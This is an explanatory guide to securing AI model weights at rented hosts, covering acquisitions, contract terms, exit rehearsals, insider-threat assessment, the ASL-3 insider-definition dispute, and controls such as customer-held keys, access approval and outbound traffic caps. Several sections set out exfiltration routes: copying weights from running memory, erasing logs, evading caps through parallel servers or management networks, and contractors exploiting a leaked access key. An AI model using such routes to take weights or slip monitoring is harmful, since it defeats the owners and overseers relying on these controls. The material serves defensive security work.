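Ownership can change after the buyer has signed. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says the platform has more than 3 million models and is used by over 200,000 companies. It promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder, will keep supporting rival chips and clouds, and won't require anyone to use Nvidia's computers.

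Critics doubt that incentives will stay the same. One told Fortune (2026) that Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to release and load models, acts as a gatekeeper, and that Nvidia's ownership creates a reason to favour Nvidia's products. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points to the information Nvidia will gain, such as which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. The announcement includes no promise about this information. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post by the small technology firm noze, points out that Nvidia made its commitments in a blog post.

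The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it will behave as the owner.

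A company that uses open models can protect itself with little effort by keeping its own copy of each model it depends on, with the fingerprint and the licence, and loading the model from that copy. It should also check where its software loads files from. noze notes that Hugging Face's library uses the company's own site by default, so a server that appears to be independent may stop working if it restarts and can't reach that site. An administrator can change the default in a few minutes but has to know about it.

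### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

The purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, showed how quickly a new owner can put a service at risk. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because it believed Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia reported that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns or controls the other company.

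OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the longest its contract allowed. Cursor's customers weren't parties to that contract, but according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could keep using supported models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. A company that allowed only the built-in service would have had to approve a new supplier or move to a different model.

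OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, two days after Cursor became Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes OpenAI's most capable models and adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and Clubic notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal.

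Customers who spent the autumn moving to another tool could not have known how the dispute would end, though they may feel that they wasted their effort. News of the purchase came almost five months before the proposed cut-off, so a customer that started testing an alternative then would have had twice as long to prepare as one that waited for OpenAI's notice. Customers should also want the same right that OpenAI used. If a competitor buys the X-ray company's host, the company needs to be able to leave without paying for the rest of a three-year contract.

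### Contract terms and weak answers

A contract can require the provider to disclose facts the customer has no other way to learn, and it determines who pays when something goes wrong, but it can't stop a dishonest administrator from copying a file.

| Term | What to ask for | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff location | A list of countries from which anyone can reach the machines, with notice before it grows | "Our staff follow strict policies", with no list |
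| Subcontractors | Names, countries and tasks; time to object before a new one starts | A web page that the provider may change without telling anyone |
| Breach notice | A fixed number of hours, and a definition that includes copied or altered weights | "Without undue delay", for personal data only |
| Audit rights | Full reports every year, answers about failed tests, and an inspection after a serious incident | A summary, or an inspection only if the provider agrees at the time |
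| Suspension | Advance notice and reasons where the law allows, and a period in which to retrieve data | A right to suspend at any time for any risk, with immediate deletion |
| Deletion | Dates for deleting weights, checkpoints, snapshots and backups, with written confirmation | "We delete data in line with our normal cycle" |
| Change of owner | Prompt notice and a right to leave without penalty | The provider may transfer the contract to anyone |
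| Usage data | Use only for running, securing and billing the service | "To improve our products" |

Many contracts require the provider to report a breach only if it involves personal data, because privacy law requires notification in those cases. A model's weights may contain no personal data, so the provider could discover that an intruder had copied them and have no contractual duty to tell the owner. The underlying problem, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, is that the industry lacks a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft or tampering with a checkpoint. The contract's definition of a breach therefore has to list these events explicitly.

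Liability is often the weakest part of a cloud contract, because the provider commonly limits it to about a year's fees. If the X-ray company pays €100,000 a year and loses a model that represents most of its value, it may recover no more than €100,000. A higher limit for breaches of confidentiality is worth asking for, but no provider will accept liability for the value of a customer's whole business in return for server rental fees. The company should treat the contract as a source of information about the provider and choose its technical protections as though it will receive no compensation.

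Small customers often can't negotiate, but they can compare providers' standard terms. A provider whose standard contract lists its subcontractors and deletion periods is a better choice than one that offers these terms only to large customers. Small customers should also save a dated copy of every web page the contract refers to.

### Rehearsing the exit

Whether a customer can really leave depends on how long the move takes compared with the warning it gets. Cursor's customers would have had 76 days. The withdrawal of Fable 5 from Bedrock in June left its users far less. A rehearsal should therefore cover an orderly departure and a sudden one, and the X-ray company could run both on its hospital-report summariser:

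1. **List what has to move.** This includes the weights and their fingerprints, the instructions given to the model, test cases, logs that the law requires the company to keep, and encryption keys. It also marks what can't move. If a company fine-tunes a provider's proprietary model, it can usually take its training data away but not the adapted weights.
2. **Copy everything to the second host and time it.** Two terabytes take about four and a half hours over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second. A 200-terabyte archive of scans takes more than 18 days over the same line, so the company may need a faster connection or a second copy that it keeps up to date.
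3. **Compare the results.** The company runs the same invented reports on both systems and asks a radiologist to check the summaries. If the fallback uses a different model, this step may take longer than all the copying.
4. **Block the old host.** For a day of testing, the network refuses every connection to it. Hidden dependencies appear quickly, such as a login service or a library that downloads a file at startup.
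5. **Switch without warning.** A manager announces that the main host has gone, and the team restores the service using only what it has outside that host. Doctors can wait only minutes for this workload, so the fallback must already be running.
6. **Ask the old host to delete a test copy.** The request covers backups, and the company records how long the confirmation takes and what it says.

The last step tests the provider's procedure but can't prove that no copy remains, and a deletion certificate is only the provider's statement that none does. The company can better protect stored backups by holding the encryption key and then destroying it, but this doesn't affect any copy made while the weights were unencrypted.

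Rehearsals cost money, and the second host needs the same checks and protections as the first. The company can do without the website assistant for days, so a written plan and a saved copy of the manuals are enough for it. The summariser needs a full rehearsal every year, and another whenever the host's owner, terms or model changes. If the orderly move takes 90 days and the contract gives 60 days' notice, the company has to negotiate a longer notice period or shorten the move before it sends any patient records.

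## Assessing the risk that provider employees take model weights

A model owner considering a particular host can ask who at that company could copy the weights. Audit reports rarely include this information, and nobody publishes reliable figures on how often provider insiders try. The owner therefore has to assess each job role by what people in it can access, what record they would leave, and why one of them might try to copy the weights. The owner can then rank the weak points, which is more useful than estimating a probability that nobody can check.

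### The roles that touch the machines

The owner can do most of the assessment with a questionnaire and a call to the host's security team.

1. List every place where the weights exist, including backups and checkpoints, and mark the places where they are readable.
2. Ask how many people can touch, log in to or reprogram the machines in each place. Count contractors, the landlord's staff and any automated agents with administrator rights.
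3. Record who can give those people orders or waive a rule for them.
4. Write down which of their actions leave a record, who keeps it and whether the person could alter it.
5. Note the likely motive, and whether anyone would notice before a copy left the site or only afterwards.
6. Start with any role in which one person can reach readable weights and also control the records.

The table gives typical answers for ordinary machines without confidential computing. A particular host may do better or worse.

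| Role | Usual access | What should leave a record | Likely motive | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware technician | Drives, boards and cables, usually without a login | Door badges, cameras, repair tickets, serial numbers of parts | A bribe or threat from outside | High for a missing part, low for tampering during an approved repair |
| System administrator | Servers and the control plane | Logins, commands, new copies of storage, large transfers | Money, a grievance, a job offer from a rival | Good if somebody else keeps the logs, poor if not |
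| Firmware or support engineer | Low-level software and fault reports, often from another country | Software updates and support sessions | Recruitment by a state or a criminal group | Low, because the work looks like ordinary maintenance |
| Executive | Often no login, but authority over people who have one | Orders and approvals, if anyone writes them down | Advantage over a competitor | Low inside the company, unless a member of staff reports it |

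How soon a theft is detected matters as much as how likely it is to be detected. A technician who steals a drive will probably prompt an inquiry within a day, and if the drive is encrypted, the thief gains nothing. An administrator who copies readable weights on a Saturday may also be easy to identify, but by Monday the owner's only remedy is to sue. An owner should therefore not rely much on a log that nobody reads until after an incident.

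Executives are easy to leave out of the assessment because they seldom appear on a list of accounts. But requiring two people to approve each access gives little protection if both report to an executive who wants the weights.

### Permission to use the weights and access to the machines

When asked about insiders, hosts often give the number of people with authorised access to the weights, meaning those the owner has allowed to read or move the file. A larger group has access to machines that process the weights but no permission to read them. Whether those people could take the weights anyway depends on the technical barriers between the machine and the file. Conversely, a person may have permission to use the weights through software that makes it very hard to take them.

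Suppose the X-ray company asks these questions of the GPU company that will train its image-reading model. The GPU company says none of its staff have permission to read customers' weights. When asked about the machines, it says 30 technicians can enter the hall, eight administrators can log in to the servers during training, and two executives can approve emergency access. Three of the administrators can also change or delete the logs.

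None of the host's employees is authorised to access the model weights, but 40 of them have access. If the drives are encrypted, most of the technicians could do little alone. The three administrators pose the greatest risk, because any one of them could copy a checkpoint and delete the evidence from the logs. The X-ray company should ask the host to move the logs out of the administrators' reach before it examines how the host vets its technicians.

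### What RAND says about insiders

RAND lists disgruntled employees among SL3 attackers, along with criminal hacking groups and industrial spies. Its list of ways to steal weights also includes outsiders bribing or extorting employees, or placing an agent in a job at the target.

An employee who takes model weights is often working for an outside attacker. If a technician earns $80,000 a year, the $1 million budget of an SL3 attacker equals more than 12 years of salary. Background checks at hiring do little to protect against an offer of that size made five years later.

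RAND recommends that developers cut the number of people authorised to access model weights and run a programme to detect insider threats. A model owner who rents computers also has to ask about the host's staff, and depends on the host for the answers.

### Insider cases that have become public

The best-documented case of an employee taking trade secrets from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. US prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 1,000 of them over about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began, when it learned that Ding had presented himself at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at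 the office while he was in China. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding took documents containing his own employer's secrets, not model weights. His case shows that a large company with a strong security team can miss slow copying by a trusted engineer for more than a year. It is weaker evidence that an employee could take a leading model's weights the same way, because they can fill a terabyte or more and are harder to move unnoticed.

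Nickolas Sharp, a developer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his administrator access in 2020 to copy gigabytes of company data and shortened how long some logs were kept. He then posed as an outside hacker and demanded a ransom. Investigators traced him because his connection dropped briefly and exposed his home IP address.

Two cases come closer to a host's staff taking a customer's property. In 2020 Shopify, which hosts online shops, said that two members of its support team had obtained transaction records belonging to fewer than 200 merchants. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, took data on about 100 million people from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. She had left AWS years earlier and got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured, rather than through an employee's access.

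Suppliers' staff have also misused AI models without taking the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

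No public case seems to involve a provider's employee taking a customer's model weights. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because weights have been worth stealing for only a few years and some thefts may have gone unnoticed. A host that caught an employee would also have strong reasons not to publicize it. In the cases of Ding, Sharp and the labelling contractors, an outside event or luck exposed the insider. But monitoring may catch many other insiders whose cases are never reported, so we can't judge from these cases how well it works.

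### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

The protection offered by a promise to secure weights against insiders depends on how it defines an insider, and a public argument in November 2025 showed how differently people can read such a promise. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights covered by its ASL-3 standard, including attempts by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. A footnote to "internal employees" excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Insiders without such access are "basic" and remain in scope.

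Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version list in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, later that month.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, and he concluded that this includes teams at the companies that host Claude. Claude was available in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so its weights had to be in many of those companies' ordinary data centres, and Microsoft had just become a third host. If a senior executive at one of the three ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then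 read the weights from a running server. He believed most data centres lacked the defences described in Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference.

Habryka didn't think it reckless to host Claude in this way. He wanted to know whether the policy's wording could be relied on.

Two Anthropic employees answered Habryka. Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every place where it deploys models and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. Holden Karnofsky replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the May change. These answers are compatible, because a standard applied everywhere can still omit a particular attacker. If it does, equal treatment of cloud sites gives no assurance about that attacker. Habryka reported that Clinton later sent a short reply that also relied on the May change.

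Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives some support to Clinton's answer. It requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval of access to deployed models. Outsiders can't see how well the partners apply these controls, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss individual partners.

The two sides also disagreed about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky included people at partner companies and thought the definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA supported him. Habryka said everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own people. Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, although the footnote refers to access to systems. He thought partner employees were covered if they could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic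 was highly protected against them, but he said this judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details.

| Person | Footnote taken literally, with hosts' staff as insiders | Karnofsky's explanation | Habryka's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host's technician who can reach the machines but may not read the weights | Excluded | Covered | Covered, as an outsider |
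| Host's executive who orders a theft | Excluded if the executive has access to the systems | At first excluded, then unclear | Covered, as corporate espionage |

The text supports Habryka's reading of who is an insider, because the footnote depends on the words "internal employees". It is less clear that Anthropic broke the promise, since that depends on whether a host's team could extract the weights in practice, and neither side published evidence that would settle this.

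### Habryka's estimates and the objections to them

Habryka estimated that the broad definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber those who did. Habryka later put the number of people with both opportunity and motive in the hundreds, or possibly only the tens. The larger estimate is therefore best taken as a guess at how many people have access to the machines.

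He also estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team capable of the work. Both figures are personal guesses, and he described an attempt as unlikely.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that such a theft would be a serious crime, could send executives to prison and would permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite the legal danger. He imagined a company where 30% of the share price depends on having the best model, and where stolen weights would raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of being caught, the theft is profitable on average unless exposure would cost more than 30% of that value. But this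 calculation leaves out prison, which executives would face rather than shareholders. Karnofsky also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners.

A commenter also objected that standing next to a server is different from having access to its data, citing AWS's Nitro system, which is supposed to leave even the most privileged staff no way to read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in those claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often succeeded. The review is good evidence that an ordinary AWS administrator couldn't read customers' data. It is weaker evidence that a team with special tools, management support and weeks to work couldn't, and it doesn't cover other hosts.

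Karnofsky's strongest argument was that the main danger from models of that generation was misuse by individuals or small terrorist groups, so the standard needed to stop opportunistic thieves. If a rival cloud company had a copy of Claude, that would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic but would add little to this danger. However, another commenter pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the policy excludes people with privileged access from the threats it covers, a criminal group that hijacks one of their accounts may get in through the same gap, even though the policy is meant to cover criminal groups.

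### What developers' policies promise now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but says it can't commit to following the policy's industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the February rewrite lowered none of the existing protections.

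The strictest recommendation on insiders applies to developers of AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams. They should show that even malicious employees and other insiders with the highest level of access could not use such a system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on everyone up to the developer's chief executive. The recommendation doesn't specify whether "other insiders" includes a hosting provider's staff.

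In the same part of the policy, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation without treating them as threats to its weights. That might be sensible for preventing catastrophes, but it wouldn't protect a smaller company whose host wants to copy its product.

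Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic (2026) also requires suppliers that host its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These terms give Anthropic a way to check its hosts, within the usual limits of such certificates.

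Other developers' published frameworks are no more specific on this point. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, recommends RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, and these levels cover insiders from SL3 upward. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists access controls, monitoring and independent audits. Neither seems to state how well a developer must be able to protect its weights from the management of the company hosting them. This matters less to Google, which owns most of its computers, than to a developer that rents them from competitors.

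A smaller model owner can avoid the ambiguity in its own contracts and security policy by stating whether "insider" includes the host's technicians, contractors and executives, and whether "access" means permission to read the weights or the ability to reach the machines.

### What a headcount can and can't tell

The gap between Habryka's two estimates matters because each additional person might try to take the weights. No public data supports a particular rate of attempts, so this example assumes that one person in 100,000 makes an attempt in a given year. If people decide independently, the earlier formula for repeated attacks puts the chance of at least one attempt in a year among 3,000 people at 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3000, or about 3%. For 75 people, the middle of the smaller range, it is 0.075%. At ten times the assumed rate, the results are about 26% and 0.75%, so the larger group is still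 far more exposed. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the 3% chance of an attempt becomes roughly a 0.3% chance of a theft.

The formula assumes that one person's decision has no effect on another's, which is doubtful. An intelligence service that has recruited one administrator may ask for an introduction to a second. Layoffs can anger a whole department in the same week, and an executive can give an order to a full team at once. When people act together, attempts are less frequent than the formula predicts, but each is more dangerous. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 3,000 people form 300 teams of ten that always act together, and that one team in 100,000 makes an attempt each year. The chance of any attempt in a given year falls to 0.3%, but each attempt now involves ten people, enough to defeat a rule that two people must approve.

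Employees also differ in motive and opportunity. A recruiter would approach the 75 people with the best access first. If they were 20 times as likely as everyone else to attempt a theft, they would account for about a third of expected attempts, despite being only 2.5% of the 3,000. They would probably account for a larger share of successful thefts, because they have fewer barriers to cross. Removing 1,000 technicians who can only touch encrypted drives would therefore barely improve security, even though it would greatly reduce the headcount.

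Habryka's 6% concerns a decision by a company's leadership, which doesn't become less likely when the company employs fewer technicians. A model owner whose host is also a competitor has to consider that risk separately.

At the assumed rate, the chance that any of the 40 people at the X-ray company's host will try to take the weights in a given year is about 0.04%. The company can do little with that estimate, but it can ask the host to remove the three administrators' ability to erase the logs.

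## Limiting staff access with permissions, keys and outbound caps

Several protections work without the memory encryption and attestation of confidential computing, including keeping the logs out of administrators' reach. Organisations usually start with the easiest, deleting spare copies of the weights, and some eventually rent machines that the host's own staff can't log in to. Each measure stops only some employees from copying the weights.

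### Fewer copies and fewer authorised people

A training run leaves behind many copies of the model's weights. If the X-ray company saves a checkpoint every hour, a 30-day run produces 720 of them, and the host's backup system may copy each one again. The company needs the latest few to restart after a failure, and perhaps one a day to see how training went. If software deletes the rest, about 35 files remain. Backups of the deleted checkpoints need to be deleted too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can expose weights even when the inference server protects them well.

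The company then shortens the list of people and programs that may read those files. Most researchers only send the model inputs and study its outputs, so they don't need permission to read them. If permissions expire after a month, people who leave the project lose access without anyone having to keep track of them.

If only staff who need the weights can read them, a bribed researcher outside that group can't copy them, and hackers have fewer accounts worth hijacking. This restriction has little effect on the host's system administrators, who control the storage machines and may not need the owner's permission to open a file. An executive who loses permission can have it restored.

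### Approval by two people

The remaining authorised people shouldn't be able to open the weights alone. To get access at Anthropic, an employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. A thief who hijacks one account therefore still needs to deceive or recruit somebody else. Once granted, the permission expires automatically.

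An employee who can change the software that handles the weights might be able to reach them without requesting access. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some code changes in this area and a cryptographic signature on every change. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do in 2025. A buyer should ask its host how many people can skip the second approval in an emergency, and who checks afterwards.

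A two-person approval rule stops a lone administrator who has to use the approved route, but not two who cooperate. If both approvers at the host report to the same executive, the customer can act as the second approver.

### Customer approval of support access

Microsoft and Google both sell tools that let customers approve or refuse staff access to their data. With Customer Lockbox for Azure, a Microsoft engineer who can't solve a problem with ordinary tools asks an internal system for temporary extra permissions. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer gets an email and can approve or refuse. Access then lasts for a stated period. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

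Lockbox covers Azure services including virtual machines, storage and OpenAI, but the customer has to switch it on and appoint approvers before a request arrives. Microsoft also lists cases in which it won't ask for approval, including emergencies such as a major outage or an urgent abuse investigation, legal demands, and accidents in which an engineer sees customer data while fixing something else. Microsoft says emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data.

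Google's Access Approval works similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, a cryptographic signature protects each request from alteration, and the customer can revoke an active approval at any time. Access Approval applies only to supported services that the customer has enrolled, so a buyer should check that its model service is among them. In an urgent outage, Google's system may approve a request without waiting for the customer, and the log marks the approval as automatic. A customer that can't accept this can require a signature from a key it manages, combined with the Key Access Justifications feature.

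Both products mainly restrict support engineers. They work within the provider's own access system, so they can't stop someone who gets into the machine another way.

### Access logs that the customer can read

An approval shows what an engineer asked to do, while Google's companion product, Access Transparency, records what the engineer did. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry includes the action, time and reason, and the employee's location, employer and job category. A customer could therefore notice that a contractor in an unexpected country had opened its data. Lockbox's own log is narrower and covers requests, approvals, refusals and expiries.

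According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the Access Transparency log omits access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems, which run code that several people have reviewed. If a customer has used its own settings to give a Google employee permission, that employee's actions are recorded in a separate audit log, and only if the customer has enabled it.

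Access logs deter administrators from stealing and help identify a thief, but they don't prevent copying. The customer should send the logs to storage that the host can't change and set an alert for any access not covered by an open support ticket. An executive who orders a theft probably won't appear in the logs, though the employee who carries it out may.

### Keys held by the customer

Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of Lockbox, considers well-managed encryption keys the best protection against improper access, even by Microsoft's staff. That is a fair judgement about stored files. It doesn't hold for a model in use, as the steps of loading one make clear:

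1. The X-ray company encrypts its weights with a data key. It encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its own key system, then uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. To start the model, the host's server sends the encrypted data key to the company's key system.
3. The key system checks the request, decrypts the data key and returns it.
4. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators.
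5. The company withdraws its permission. Nobody can now use its key system to open the stored file, but the weights in the accelerators remain readable until the server stops.

The chip needs the unencrypted values, so an administrator who controls the running server could copy them from its memory without requesting the master key. The administrator might also find the data key in that memory.

Large providers support this arrangement for storage. AWS (2023) describes an external key store that keeps the master key in equipment outside AWS's data centres. Google's Key Access Justifications attach a reason to each request for an externally managed key (Google Cloud, *Access Approval documentation*), so the customer can question a request that doesn't match any work it has ordered.

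A customer-held key prevents a technician who steals a drive or an administrator who copies a backup from reading the weights. It can also limit how long the weights are exposed. If the X-ray company runs its report-drafting model for two hours each night and shuts it down afterwards, the weights are readable for 14 of the week's 168 hours, or about 8% of the time. During a month-long training run, the weights are readable the whole time.

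If the key system goes offline, the server can't restart the model. If the company loses its only master key, it can never decrypt its copy of the model, so it needs a spare key in a separate place, under the two-person rule.

### Machines without an operator login

On most rented machines, the host's administrators can log in to the system underneath the customer's software. AWS designed its Nitro servers without that login. Dedicated cards handle storage and networking, a security chip blocks unauthorised firmware changes, and a minimal hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) keeps customers apart. AWS operators can maintain the servers only through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

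AWS put this promise into its general terms in 2023, stating that there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" for reading or copying content on a Nitro virtual machine or an encrypted storage volume attached to it. The clause doesn't cover unencrypted volumes, which customers can still choose.

The wording also applies only to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. For customised versions of Amazon's Nova models, AWS promises only that it won't access the model except as necessary to run the service or obey the law. This restricts what staff are allowed to do, but AWS doesn't claim that they are technically unable to access the model. A customer of a managed AI service should ask which kind of promise it is getting.

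AWS commissioned the outside review of Nitro from NCC Group. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition, describe how the reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal design documents. They examined seven claims:

- AWS staff can't log in to the underlying server.
- The administrative commands can't reach customer content.
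- Staff can't read content on a server's local storage or on encrypted volumes.
- Staff can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every such command.
- The servers run only tested and signed software, which staff can't install directly.

The reviewers found that the design fully supported all seven. They also noted that staff permissions expire quickly and that quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. They judged that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure.

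NCC Group did no hands-on testing and didn't check whether the finished system matches the design. It also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and their software, physical security, and EC2's general control plane. The review therefore provides little evidence about programming errors in the hypervisor or attacks on the hardware. Nothing in the design can stop AWS's management from building the next version differently.

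The three companies' approaches differ most in what happens when the customer does nothing:

| | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Google Access Approval and Access Transparency | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Customer approves support access | Customer approves access and sees a log of it | The design gives staff no route to content |
| Customer doesn't respond | The request expires after four days | No access, except by automatic approval in an urgent outage | No approval needed |
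| Main exceptions | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands | Urgent outages, undisclosable legal demands, automated systems | Unencrypted volumes, services outside the clause |
| Record | Requests and decisions, visible to the customer | Requests, decisions and staff actions, visible to the customer | Administrative commands, in a log that AWS keeps |

Nitro gives model owners that rent virtual machines the strongest of these protections, if AWS has built it as designed. The other two suit customers that expect to need hands-on support and want to control each time staff get access.

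### How slowly a terabyte can leave

A cap on outbound traffic limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the size of large models. The time needed to copy one over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ speed in bits per second,

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, which is about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

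| Outbound speed | A trillion weights, one byte each | The same model at half a byte per weight | A billion weights, two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 16 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | under 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 4.4 hours |

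The host sets the cap by measuring what the service legitimately sends out. Suppose a group of servers generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 320,000 bits per second. Allowing roughly three times as much for network overhead and busy periods gives a cap of 1 megabit per second. A thief who used the whole allowance would block customers' answers and prompt complaints within minutes, but would need more than two and a half years to copy the model's weights using only a tenth of it.

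The cap has to be low enough for the security team to react before the full model is copied out. If the team can be relied on to notice a steady leak within a week, a one-terabyte model needs a cap below about 13 megabits per second. The owner also has to watch total outbound traffic across the service. If 1,000 groups of servers each hold a copy of the model and may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different slice from each and have the full model in 2.2 hours.

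Unlike software that searches traffic for stolen files, an outbound cap doesn't need to recognise the weights. They count towards the limit even if a thief encrypts them or hides them in ordinary-looking answers.

Anthropic announced caps of this kind in May 2025 and called them preliminary and experimental. They weren't yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but Anthropic expected to reach that point over time. Setting the caps had already forced it to find out how data leaves its systems, which helped its staff detect and respond to intruders. Anthropic has not published the speeds, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for Claude.

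A thief can weaken an outbound cap by compressing the weights, rounding each one to fewer digits, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Halving the file size halves the time needed to transfer it out, from 93 days to about 46, but a cap with a large margin can still be effective.

Other routes out are a more serious problem. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an IAPS report that draws on 21 security experts, lists the main network, the separate network used to manage machines, and covert channels as ways to take weights out. If the host caps only the main network and leaves a gigabit management line open, a thief can again take the weights in 2.2 hours. Someone also has to be able to raise the cap to move a new model, and an administrator who can do so alone isn't subject to it. That is a good reason to put the limit in hardware, as RAND's SL4 requires, and to have two people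 approve any change.

An outbound cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it protects small models poorly. The X-ray company's image-reading model might have a billion weights at two bytes each, which could be copied out through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in an afternoon. Making the copy take 93 days would require a cap of about 2,000 bits per second, too slow even for many training logs. The company should focus instead on controlling keys and limiting the access of the host's administrators.

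The strictest outbound cap is to allow no outside connections. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

### Cages, escorts, cameras and destroyed drives

Physical measures deal mostly with technicians and visitors. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict entry controls at the perimeter and again at the building. In a shared building, a locked cage around the customer's machines keeps out the landlord's staff and other tenants, but not the technician who has the key. An escort has to know enough about the repair to recognise tampering, and a lack of such expertise was the weakness ProPublica found in Microsoft's digital escorts. Camera recordings are most useful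 if someone compares them with repair tickets and keeps them at least as long as a theft might go unnoticed.

When a drive fails, a technician should record its serial number and destroy it on site in front of a witness. Returning it to the manufacturer under warranty saves money but sends the data on it through the mail.

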